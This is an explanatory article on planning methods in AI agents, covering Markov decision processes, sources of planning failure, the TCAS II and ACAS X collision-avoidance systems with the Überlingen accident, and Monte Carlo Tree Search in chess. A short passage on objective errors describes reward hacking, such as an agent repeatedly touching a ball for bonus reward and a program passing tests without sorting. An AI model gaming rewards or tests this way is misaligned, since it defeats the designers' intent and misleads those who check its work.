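# Planning methods in AI agents and how their failures differ

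## What planning is and where it can go wrong

In artificial intelligence, planning means comparing possible courses of action before committing to one. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a robot, or a language model that books a flight by clicking through web pages. The agent's planner predicts where each course of action would lead, scores the predicted outcomes, and picks an action. Researchers who study human thought use the word "planning" in much the same way. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as simulating the consequences of possible actions and selecting the course with the highest expected value.

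Planning is difficult mostly because there are so many possible sequences of actions to compare. An agent that makes N decisions in a row, with K options each time, has K to the power N possible sequences, so ten options over ten decisions make ten billion. Practical planners therefore take shortcuts, such as considering only some sequences, looking a few steps ahead and estimating the rest, or doing most of the computation long before the decision comes up. Many planning failures, though by no means all, come from these shortcuts.

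### States, actions and rewards

The standard way to write down a planning problem is the Markov decision process. Boutilier and Dean (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that AI, operations research, control theory and economics all worked on planning under uncertainty from different assumptions, and that many of their problems fit this one description. It has five parts, which Ghasemi, Moosavi and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning*, list as follows:

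- S, the set of states. A state holds whatever the agent has to consider when it decides.
- A, the set of actions.
- P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward: a number the agent receives at once for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which fixes how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Chess almost meets this condition, but Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* notes that the fifty-move rule breaks it, because applying the rule requires remembering earlier moves. Adding the missing history to the state fixes the problem.

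A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The planner uses a model to predict the result of an action. The model may be a set of exact rules, a simulator or a trained network. It stands in for P, which describes how the world behaves, but the two can differ.

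The horizon is how many steps ahead the planner looks. People easily confuse it with the discount factor, γ, since both can make an agent short-sighted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends at the next step, so a robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 has an expected future of twenty steps, or two seconds. A short horizon is a shortcut in the planner, whereas the discount factor is part of the objective the designers chose, so an agent that ignores the distant future because of γ is correctly following its objective.

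All of this assumes that the agent can see the whole state, but often it can't. A robot in a building, for example, sees only the room it is in. Such an agent has to plan from a probability distribution over states, called a belief state. Murphy describes computing that distribution and the best policy for it as "wildly intractable" in general, so real systems approximate here too.

### The Bellman equation

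In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced dynamic programming, a way of solving such problems efficiently. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) traces the method to one observation, the principle of optimality: the parts of an optimal solution must themselves be optimal. If the best route from Paris to Rome passes through Milan, its second half is the best route from Milan to Rome. Written for a Markov decision process, this becomes the Bellman optimality equation:

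$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

In this equation, the value of a state under the best possible behaviour is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow, for the action that makes this sum largest. The best policy takes that action. The equation is useful because it replaces a sum over an endless future with a relation between one step and the next, and because the optimal values are its only solution.

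Value iteration solves the Bellman optimality equation directly. It starts with any guess for the values, computes the equation's right-hand side for every state, replaces the guess with the results, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps are guaranteed to cut the error to under a tenth of its original size; with γ = 0.99, the same guarantee requires 230. The sweeps take little computation when there are few states. But if a state combines ten sensor readings, each with ten possible levels, there are ten billion states, and updating them all repeatedly becomes impractical.

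### Two corridors

Most of what follows uses one small example. A robot at a fork must choose between two corridors. The safe corridor gives a certain reward of 6. The other leads to one of ten doors, which the robot cannot choose. Nine of the doors give a reward of +10, and one gives a reward of −10. The episode ends after the reward, and there is no discounting.

Backward solution starts from the ends, where the values are just the rewards. One step earlier, the value of the second corridor depends on what settles the door. If it is a random draw with equal odds, the corridor is worth the average:

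0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

That beats 6, so the robot should take the second corridor. If an opponent who wants the robot to do badly picks the door, the second corridor is worth the minimum, −10, and the robot should take the safe one, even though the map and the rewards are the same.

In a tree diagram, the fork is a decision node, where the planner takes the maximum over its options. The ten doors branch from a chance node if the door is picked at random, and the planner takes the average over them. If an opponent picks the door, they branch from an opponent's node, and the planner takes the minimum. The Bellman equation above covers the random version, and replacing its average with a minimum covers the opponent version.

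In the random version, a planner can choose correctly even if its estimate of the bad door's probability is somewhat wrong. If that probability is p, the second corridor is worth 10 − 20p, which exceeds the safe corridor's 6 as long as p is below 0.2. A planner that estimates p at 0.1 still chooses correctly if the true value is 0.15, but if it is 0.25, the planner's choice is worth 1 less than the safe corridor. Discounting can also change which corridor is better. If the second corridor takes six steps longer and γ is 0.95, its value at p = 0.1 drops from 8 to about 5.9, below that of the safe corridor.

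Good planning can lead to a bad result. If the draw is fair, the correct decision still earns −10 one time in ten.

### Before or during: four families of method

Offline planning works out decisions before the agent is deployed. Online planning works out each decision when it is needed, starting from the agent's current state. For example, a robot that reaches a fork in a corridor can plan its route there (online) or follow a one-line rule that somebody worked out in advance (offline).

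The research literature often draws a slightly different line, between decision-time and background planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts MuZero, a game-playing program that searches with a model it has learned, as a decision-time planner, and names quick adaptation as the main advantage of such planners, provided that the model is accurate. Background planning, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, uses a model during training to improve the policy or the value estimates. Murphy gives the reason for wanting it: planning at decision time can be slow, and background planning moves the cost into a policy that reacts at once. (It can also run while the agent is already acting, so the match with "offline" is loose.)

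Four families of method recur. The table gives their usual forms, and there are exceptions in every row.

| Family | What it searches over | When it does the work | What it needs to know | What scores the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Actions and their possible outcomes, branch by branch | Usually online; offline if the results go into a table | The outcomes of each action, with probabilities where chance is involved | Rewards at the ends, or a formula where the search stops early |
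| Monte Carlo Tree Search | The same kind of tree, through samples | Online | A simulator it can start from any state | The average of simulated continuations, or a trained network |
| Evolutionary search | Whole plans, policies or programs, which it varies and selects | Either | Only a way to score a candidate | A simulation, a formula or a test suite |
| Reinforcement learning | Policies, or values for all states | Mostly offline, in training | Experience of the environment; a model is optional | Rewards, and value estimates learned from them |

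A decision tree here is a tree of choices and their consequences, not the classifier of the same name. Monte Carlo Tree Search uses a rule such as UCB1 to sample more from branches that look good or that it has hardly tried. Evolutionary search often works on open-loop plans, which are fixed sequences of actions.

The column on what each family needs to know leaves out differences in how methods get that information. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) separates three kinds of access to the problem. Value iteration needs the full probabilities, including the nine-to-one split between the doors. Monte Carlo Tree Search can do without them if it has a simulator, because it can replay the fork as often as the budget allows. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates a value for every action in every state, needs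 neither. It continues from the state its last action led to, and without a simulator to practise in, it learns about the bad door by going through it. Evolutionary methods require even less structure, since they typically need only an evaluation function and ignore the division into states and actions.

The families overlap, and reinforcement learning causes most of the confusion because it is a way of learning whose results can be used in a planner of another family. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, a tree search uses both to choose a move, and the results of the search then train the network. There is no good answer to whether AlphaZero is a planner or a reinforcement learner. Moerland and colleagues propose to classify borderline cases by what the method stores. By their definition, planning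 uses a model and keeps a temporary solution for some of the states, while reinforcement learning keeps a permanent solution for all of them. AlphaZero has a model and a permanent solution, so they class it as model-based reinforcement learning, along with value iteration. A drawback is that this counts Bellman's own method as learning rather than planning. For tracing failures, it is more useful to identify which component searched, which predicted and which scored.

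### Five sources of failure

When a planner's choice turns out badly, the fault can lie in the search, the model, the evaluation, the time limit or the objective. Seeing what happens to the failure as the search budget grows helps to tell these apart. This budget is the number of simulations, nodes or seconds that the planner may spend on one decision.

In a search failure, the planner misses an option that is better according to its own model and evaluator. In the version with the opponent, a planner that checks only five of the ten doors, in random order, misses the −10 half the time. The second corridor then looks like a certain +10, so the robot walks in. If the planner checks eight doors, it misses the trap one time in five, and if it checks all ten, it always finds it. More search can fix this kind of failure in principle, but a large enough tree may take too long to search.

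A deadline can produce the same mistake. The planner would have found the better option, but only after the robot had passed the fork. A larger computing budget would fix this, but there is no time to use it, so the remedies are faster hardware, a method that needs less computation, or planning offline. Kuperwajs and colleagues studied how people plan under similar time pressure. Participants traced the most rewarding path through a lattice of disks as it scrolled down a screen. They coped by looking fewer steps ahead or replanning less often, without making each calculation less precise.

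Model error occurs when the predicted result of an action differs from the real one. For example, a planner that treats the door as random when an opponent controls it computes a value of 8 for a corridor worth −10. Doubling the search budget only makes the planner reach this wrong value more reliably. Correcting the model requires information from outside the search, usually data. In model-based reinforcement learning, Murphy explains, the agent improves its policy against a possibly incorrect model, collects new experience, corrects the model, and repeats the process.

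The evaluator is whatever scores a state, plan or program during the search. Evaluation error means that its score differs from the true worth under the stated objective. This is the least predictable of the five because deeper and wider search can affect it differently. Deeper search often helps, since the actual reward replaces the estimate once the planner reaches the real end of the corridor. Wider search can have no benefit or make the result worse. For example, if every corridor in a building is truly worth 6 and the evaluator scores each one at 5 or 7 with equal odds, the score of a single corridor averages 6. A planner that looks at ten corridors will find at least one scored 7 in all but one case in 1,024, but choosing it still yields only 6. If some of the overrated corridors are truly bad, the wider search produces a worse result. Q-learning has a related weakness, as Plaat mentions,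 because it takes the maximum over uncertain estimates, so its values tend to be too high. A wide search can similarly select a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong.

The remaining kind of error is an objective error, in which the stated objective, correctly measured, is not what the designers wanted. For example, a robot might earn the +10 behind the nine doors by reaching a charging point, but knock over a shelf on the way that the reward function does not include. The planner works correctly in this case. Better search does not fix the error and may expose it, since a stronger planner can find a damaging route to a high score that a weaker one overlooks. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent with an extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it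 repeatedly instead of playing the match.

The risk of such errors depends partly on where the objective comes from. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* contrasts engineers outside reinforcement learning, who usually minimise a physical cost such as time or energy, with designers in standard reinforcement learning, who often shape or tune the reward until the behaviour looks right. Most errors in the objective have no simple fix, but some reward tuning is provably safe. Adding a bonus for moving from one state to another leaves the best policy unchanged if the bonus equals γ times a score for the new state minus the score for the old one. With γ = 1, the football player loses whatever it gained by touching the ball when it lets go.

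Whether a failure is an evaluation error or an objective error depends on how we interpret the stated objective. Suppose a search for a program that sorts lists uses a test suite as the evaluator, and the winning program passes every test without sorting anything. If the objective was to sort lists, this is an evaluation error because the tests mismeasured it. If it was to pass the tests, the program met the objective, but the objective was wrong. A trained policy can add another complication, goal misgeneralisation, where the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

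Increasing the budget is therefore a good test for failures of search and time, but a poor way to tell model errors from objective errors, because both persist with more search and can get worse. Comparing the prediction with what happened distinguishes them. If the model is faulty, the robot expects 8 per trip but averages less than that over many trips. If the objective is faulty, the robot collects the 8 it expected, but the shelf ends up on the floor.

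## Decision trees and fixed rules: aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that warns the pilots of an impending collision and instructs them to climb or descend. Engineers have designed two such systems, which fail in different ways. They wrote the rules by hand for TCAS II, which airliners have carried since the 1990s. For ACAS X, its intended successor, they specified how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer worked out the advice.

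### Three kinds of tree

The tree diagram of the two corridors, which the planner solved backwards from the ends, is a decision-analysis tree. In machine learning, "decision tree" usually means a tree of if-then tests. A robot might test whether its battery is below 20%, then whether it is carrying anything fragile, and take the safe corridor if both are true. This tree is a policy, which the robot follows at the fork without making any predictions. The person or program that wrote the tests had to compare the options beforehand.

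Behaviour trees, common in video games and robotics, organise tasks. Their leaves are checks and actions, such as "is the door open?" or "drive through", and each succeeds, fails or is still running. A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails, while a fallback node tries them in order until one succeeds. With a fallback node, the robot could try the second corridor, find the door locked and return to the safe one. The program runs through the tree many times a second, so the robot can react to changes. But it tries the alternatives in the order the designer gave them, regardless of how good each one is.

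TCAS II consists mostly of if-then tests. ACAS X applies the decision-analysis calculation to millions of situations.

### The rules of TCAS II

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces TCAS to two collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, which together killed 226 people. A TCAS unit tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It extends both flight paths in a straight line and computes when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both the time and the distance are small, the unit simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g. It selects the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent rate that gives enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the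 units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

TCAS therefore does a little planning, using a model in which pilots follow each advisory exactly. Engineers also added many rules for handling noisy sensors, slow pilots and several intruders at once, and for deciding when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007) credits TCAS with preventing several catastrophic accidents. At the time, more than 25,000 aircraft carried it.

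The rules for reversing an advisory had a weakness. The German accident investigation bureau, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), lists four conditions that all had to hold:

- The predicted separation at the closest point is greater in the new direction than in the original one, and greater than 100 feet.
- The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds have passed since the first advisory.
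- At least four seconds remain before the predicted collision.

The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots distrust the system.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations and noticed the conflict late. At 21:34:49 he instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later the TCAS units issued advisories, "climb" for the Tupolev and "descend" for the Boeing. The Boeing's captain descended, while the Tupolev's captain kept following the controller's instruction, although a copilot twice pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet at 21:35:32, and all 71 people on board died.

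A reversal, with the Boeing climbing, might have prevented the collision, but the BFU found that the conditions for one had not arisen. The altitude conditions are the more likely reason, since the two timing conditions left a window of about 23 seconds and can't have been the obstacle. To get a "climb" advisory, the Boeing already had to be more than 100 feet above the Tupolev, and two aircraft that descend together may never get that far apart.

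According to the BFU, engineers had developed a remedy before the accident, a change to the TCAS logic called CP 112, but Kochenderfer and colleagues place the change after it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later simulated the encounter with CP 112. In the simulation, TCAS issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft sufficiently if the Boeing's crew had followed it. Version 7.1 of TCAS II, the successor to the version on both aircraft, has a revised reversal rule for such cases.

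The immediate causes of the collision were the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory. The reversal rule was not a cause, and the BFU does not list it as one. Eurocontrol's analysis showed that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The investigators identified inadequate night staffing and contradictory regulations as underlying causes. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. It gave the crew no clear direction for when the controller and TCAS contradicted each other.

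The first fault in TCAS was a model error, because the designers had assumed that pilots would comply and one did the opposite. The reversal rule then prevented the manoeuvre that could have compensated. A faster computer would not have fixed either problem. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that repairing this one situation does not solve the general problem, since radar recordings show pilots responding in many ways that the logic does not anticipate. The logic is also difficult to modify, according to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*.

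### ACAS X: a table computed in advance

The US Federal Aviation Administration leads the development of ACAS X, and Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, pioneered the method. The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. The state includes the positions and velocities of both aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories, including none. The transition probabilities describe how the aircraft are likely to move, given how pilots tend to respond. The designers set a large penalty for a near mid-air collision and small penalties for issuing an advisory, reversing it or requiring a steeper climb or descent.

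These penalties determine how cautious the system is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1,000 for a near collision and 1 for an alert. An alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.001. If the designers raise the penalty for an alert to 10, it has to lower the probability by more than 0.01. Pilots then get fewer alerts but face a higher risk of a near collision.

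Dynamic programming starts from the moment of the potential collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards. Suppose that in some state one step earlier, doing nothing leads to a near collision 30% of the time and a "climb" advisory leads to one 5% of the time. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 300, and the advisory has an expected cost of 50 plus 1 for the alert. The program stores "climb" and a cost of 51 for that state, then uses the 51 to compute costs for the states one step before it.

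This is the same calculation as for the two corridors. It remains feasible because many paths lead through the same state, which the program has to solve only once. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the possible trajectories outnumber the particles in the universe, but the model needs at most about 10 million states. The computation took about ten minutes on a single processor thread of a desktop computer, and the resulting table occupied about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system uses its sensors once a second to estimate the state as a probability distribution, then looks up the best advisory. The slow part of the planning is finished before take-off, so the time limit in the air matters little.

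When the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the optimised advice is sometimes to wait, which TCAS does not do. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. During the wait, one aircraft may drift above the other, and the system can then choose the right direction with more confidence.

A simplified version of the model shows how an assumption about pilots affects the table. If every pilot takes exactly five seconds to react, an alert in the last five seconds before a collision is useless, but the model still penalizes it, so the optimal policy is not to alert. Some real pilots react faster, and an alert could save them. More computation would not change the policy, because it is already optimal for the model. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety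 can suffer when pilots depart from a fixed response model. The model for the real ACAS X assigns some probability to a wide range of delays.

### Simulated results against TCAS

Kochenderfer and colleagues report that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. The two systems faced identical simulated encounters, and the article's counts of advisories allow a closer look:

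| Type of encounter | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended vertical separation of 500 feet | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Intended vertical separation of 1,000 feet | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |
| Other | 36,792 | 29,144 | −21% |
| All | 88,474 | 58,549 | −34% |

The 40% figure matches the counts only if the parallel approaches are excluded; including them gives a reduction of 34%. The article also claims a 54% improvement in safety, but its own figures give a 46% reduction in risk. The risk of a near mid-air collision, as a fraction of the risk without any system, was 0.0896 with TCAS and 0.0480 with ACAS X. The 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remains with ACAS X.

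Even at the lower figures, ACAS X did clearly better on both safety and alerts, which is harder than improving one while worsening the other. But the figures come from the developers' own simulations. Over six rounds of data, the team ran each version of the logic through four sets of test encounters, agreed on changes and ran it again. The final figures may therefore somewhat overstate ACAS X's performance, since the team had adjusted the logic using the same kind of test.

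The clearest failure occurred in parallel approaches, where two aircraft landing side by side fly close together on purpose. The designers had left this procedure out of the model because it carries little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. The table therefore treated normal landings as potential collisions. The proposed remedy for this model error is to adapt the logic to such approaches, possibly with additional information from the neighbouring aircraft.

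### Checking the table

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, looked for unsafe advice in the table. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Proving each entry safe individually was impractical because there were too many cases. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) puts the number at half a trillion or more.

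They instead worked out, for each advisory, the region in which it is safe. Take a pilot who receives an instruction to climb at a rate *u* or faster, while the aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder is *v*. If the pilot reacts at once but accelerates no harder than the required minimum, *a*, the height gained after *t* seconds is

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{until the aircraft reaches the rate } u \\ ut - \dfrac{(u-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

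Any pilot who complies will be at or above this height, so an intruder that always stays more than 100 feet below this path, or more than 500 feet to the side, is safe. For example, two aircraft might be in level flight at the same altitude when one is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If it accelerates upward at a quarter of g, it needs about five and a half seconds to gain 100 feet. If the pilot also stays level for five seconds before reacting, the total is about ten and a half seconds. With less time than that, this advisory cannot guarantee safety.

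Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to prove that advice inside these regions never leads to a near collision under their assumptions. They then compared the regions with the advice in the table. The advice was provably safe for parts of the table, but in other states they found counterexamples, where a pilot who followed the advice could end up in a near collision. They passed these results to the ACAS X developers, with whom they were working closely.

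A counterexample does not prove that the table is wrong. The method rejected any advisory that was not safe for all time, even if ACAS X would have strengthened or reversed it a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) relaxed this requirement by accepting advisories that the system could still correct, and again found conflicts with the table's advice. Some conflicts may also arise because the designers wanted few alerts as well as few collisions, so the optimal table can allow a small risk that a proof of safety would rule out.

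The proofs also depend on a model. Jeannin and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed. At Überlingen the Tupolev had just started to descend, so the proof would not have covered the Boeing's encounter. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* comes closer to such cases by modeling two pilots who decide independently.

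This kind of checking now takes less work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that automatically derives a usable formula for the safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the ACAS X proof to show how engineers can replace one formula for the safe region with another without redoing the whole argument.

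### What inspection buys

Hand-written rules fail in situations that no rule covers, or where two sensible rules combine badly. A computed table has an answer for every state in its model, including combinations no engineer considered, but the answer is only as good as the model and the costs. Which is easier to inspect depends on what the inspector is looking for.

An engineer can read the four conditions for a reversal and see that two aircraft descending together might never meet them. This readability is an advantage, and CP 112 shows that engineers had found the weakness in time. But finding it did not prevent the collision, because the two aircraft still used the old logic. Readability also declines as rules accumulate. Each TCAS rule may be clear, but it is hard to predict what all the rules together will do in an unusual encounter.

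Nobody can read the ACAS X table in this way, but people can inspect the model and the costs, which are much smaller, and a computer can check every stored point against a safety condition. Changes are also simpler, because engineers can recompute the table and upload it without changing the code. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists versions for airliners, helicopters, and large and small drones.

Compressing the table can undo some of this. Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce a simplified collision avoidance policy so that it would fit on limited hardware. When they checked the networks with a verification tool, they found thousands of cases of unsafe advice.

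A trained network can also be used to produce a readable policy. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, trains a tree of if-then tests to imitate the network. It repeatedly lets the tree control the agent, records the action the network would have taken in each state that comes up, and fits a new tree to all the examples collected so far. A small tree cannot copy everything the network does, but many mistakes are harmless. VIPER therefore gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected reward, according to the network's value estimates.

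People can read the resulting policy, and verification tools can handle it more easily. Any proof applies only to the tree, so the designers have to deploy it rather than the network and accept any performance lost in the copying. Other methods avoid the copying by training a tree directly through reinforcement learning. Either way, a tree is readable only if it is small and its tests refer to meaningful quantities such as altitude or closing speed. A tree with thousands of tests on individual pixels would be about as hard to understand as the network. If the network learned from a simulator in which every pilot obeys, a faithful copy will have the same fault, and an inspector will find it only by asking what happens when a pilot disobeys.

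## Monte Carlo Tree Search: traps in chess

ACAS X can look up its advice in a table because an encounter between two aircraft has few enough states. Chess has far too many positions for that, so chess programs plan online. For decades they did this with minimax, the calculation that made the second corridor worth −10 when an opponent picked the door. A minimax program considers every move, every reply and so on down to a fixed depth. It scores each position at that depth with a formula that might count the pieces, then works backwards, taking the maximum on its own turns and the minimum on the opponent's. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard refinement, skips branches that cannot change the result.

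Minimax did badly at Go, which offers many more moves per turn than chess and for which nobody had a good scoring formula. Monte Carlo Tree Search, introduced in 2006, gets around both problems. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) notes that, unlike minimax, the method needs no formula and searches promising moves more deeply than others. Programs that used it soon reached master level on a small Go board. In chess, though, the basic method played barely as well as a very shallow minimax search. One likely reason is that it misses short sequences of moves that force a loss.

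### How the search works

The program builds its tree one position at a time. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree, choosing one at each level by a fixed rule, until it reaches a position it has not visited before.
2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the position's value. In the original version it uses a rollout, in which both sides play random moves until the game ends, and takes the result as the estimate. A formula or a neural network can replace the rollout.
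4. Backpropagation: it goes back up the path and updates the visit count and the average result of every move on it.

The program repeats these steps until the search budget runs out, then plays the move with the best average.

The selection rule has to divide the budget between moves that have done well so far and moves the program has hardly tried. A gambler faces the same problem in front of a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, which mathematicians call a multi-armed bandit. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, applied a bandit rule called UCB1 at every position in the tree, and named the resulting algorithm UCT. In state *s*, UCT selects the action *a* with the highest value of

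$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of the action so far, n(s) is the number of visits to the state, and n(s, a) is the number of times the program has chosen the action there. The second term is an exploration bonus, which shrinks when the program tries the action and grows slowly while it tries others. The constant *c* sets the size of the bonus, and *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives √2 as the usual choice when results lie between 0 and 1. On the opponent's turns, the program subtracts the bonus from the average and selects the action with the lowest result, so the simulated opponent increasingly chooses the replies that are worst for the program.

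After a simulation with result R, the program adds 1 to the visit counts along the path and updates each average:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{R - Q(s,a)}{n(s,a)}$$

### Averaging against minimax

This update treats every result equally, including results from replies that a sensible opponent would never choose. In the corridor problem with an opponent, if the planner has visited each of the ten doors once, nine results of +10 and one of −10 give the second corridor an average of 8. If we ignore the exploration bonus, the next simulation goes down the second corridor again, because 8 is higher than the safe corridor's 6. The simulated opponent now picks the worst door, and another −10 lowers the average to about 6.4. One more visit to that door lowers it to 5, and the planner switches to the safe corridor.

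Minimax would have computed −10 after looking at each of the ten doors once. UCT needs only two more visits to get the decision right, but its value estimate is still far from −10. Even 170 visits to the bad door after the first ten would lower the average only to −9. In the long run the average approaches the minimax value, because the simulated opponent spends a growing share of its visits on the worst door.

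Monte Carlo Tree Search averages rollout results because a single random rollout is weak evidence about a position, and a planner that took the minimum over ten of them would often react to one unlucky rollout. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested a version that combined random sampling with minimax updates on artificial games. It chose the wrong move more often than plain averaging did.

The planner recovers quickly in the corridor because the bad result is one reply away. Suppose instead that the opponent needs three precise replies in a row to reach the bad result, each one out of ten, and that any other reply gives the robot +10. A random rollout then ends badly one time in 1,000, so the corridor's average starts at 9.98. The correct first reply averages 9.8, compared with 10 for the other nine. The search has to detect this small difference and simulate that reply often enough to find the correct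 second reply, then do the same for the third.

In a real game the losing side also has choices between these replies, and the winning side needs an answer to each. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied this in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* by hiding winning strategies in artificial game trees. As soon as the search finds a win in one branch, the simulated loser switches to another, and the search has to find a win there too. With two moves per position, each additional pair of moves before the decisive choice multiplied the search time by about 2.4.

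Early results can cause a further delay. If a corridor averages 8 after *n* visits, it takes more than *n*/8 results of −10 to pull the average below 6, which is two results after ten visits but 126 after a thousand. In one of the artificial trees, UCT needed about 560 iterations to settle on the winning strategy if its first samples happened to favour the correct side, and about 3,800 if they favoured the wrong one.

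### Traps in grandmaster games

Chess positions often contain refutations of this kind. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a level-*k* trap as a position that a player enters by mistake and from which the opponent can force a win in *k* moves. In the paper's experiments, *k* counts both sides' moves, so in a level-5 trap the opponent makes three moves and the player two. A minimax search that starts before the mistake and looks six moves ahead is certain to find such a trap.

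The researchers took 200 grandmaster games, stopped each at several points, and checked whether the player to move could step into a trap of level 5 or lower. After 47 moves, counting both sides, the player could do so in roughly 12% of the positions. Traps were somewhat more common in games where a third of the moves were random, appearing in up to 15% of positions at the same point.

They then let UCT examine about as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. Values ranged from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so a move into a trap should have scored close to −1. The table gives UCT's values on four boards, one per row.

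| Level of the trap | UCT's preferred move | Minimax's preferred move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap last on all four boards, so it would have avoided every one. But at level 5, only 0.010 separated its top-ranked move from one that loses by force, and a few unlucky rollouts could reverse that order.

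Four boards are not much evidence, and more samples might have changed the low values. To check, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap, so that every iteration visited it. UCT soon recognised the level-3 trap as lost. For the level-5 trap, UCT's value was still above −0.15 after it had run ten times as many iterations as the number of nodes minimax needed. With about five times minimax's effort, it found the level-7 trap in some runs and missed it in others. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five moves deep, although the forced win took only five moves. In the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time beyond the seventh move.

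This is mainly a search failure. The program knew the rules exactly, and the losing sequence was short enough for minimax to find with a tenth of the budget. But random rollouts score chess positions poorly, so the evaluator might also have contributed. In their other paper, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the rollouts with the scoring formula of GNU Chess, a free chess program. With 1,000 iterations, the new version scored 96.5% against a rollout version with 10,000, counting draws as half a win. Yet even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a minimax search two moves deep that used the same formula.

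The result reversed when minimax no longer had the formula and had to score each final position with one random rollout. UCT then scored 94% against a minimax search four moves deep and 96% against one six moves deep. Averaging therefore copes well with noisy scores, but it is slow to lower a move's value when a single exact reply refutes it. Chess programs need protection against such replies even when neither side is about to be checkmated. Of 50 grandmaster games, 52% contained at least one "soft trap", where a search eight moves deep valued the best move very differently from a search two moves deep.

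These results are for basic Monte Carlo Tree Search. AlphaZero later reached top strength in chess by adding a neural network to a variant of this search.

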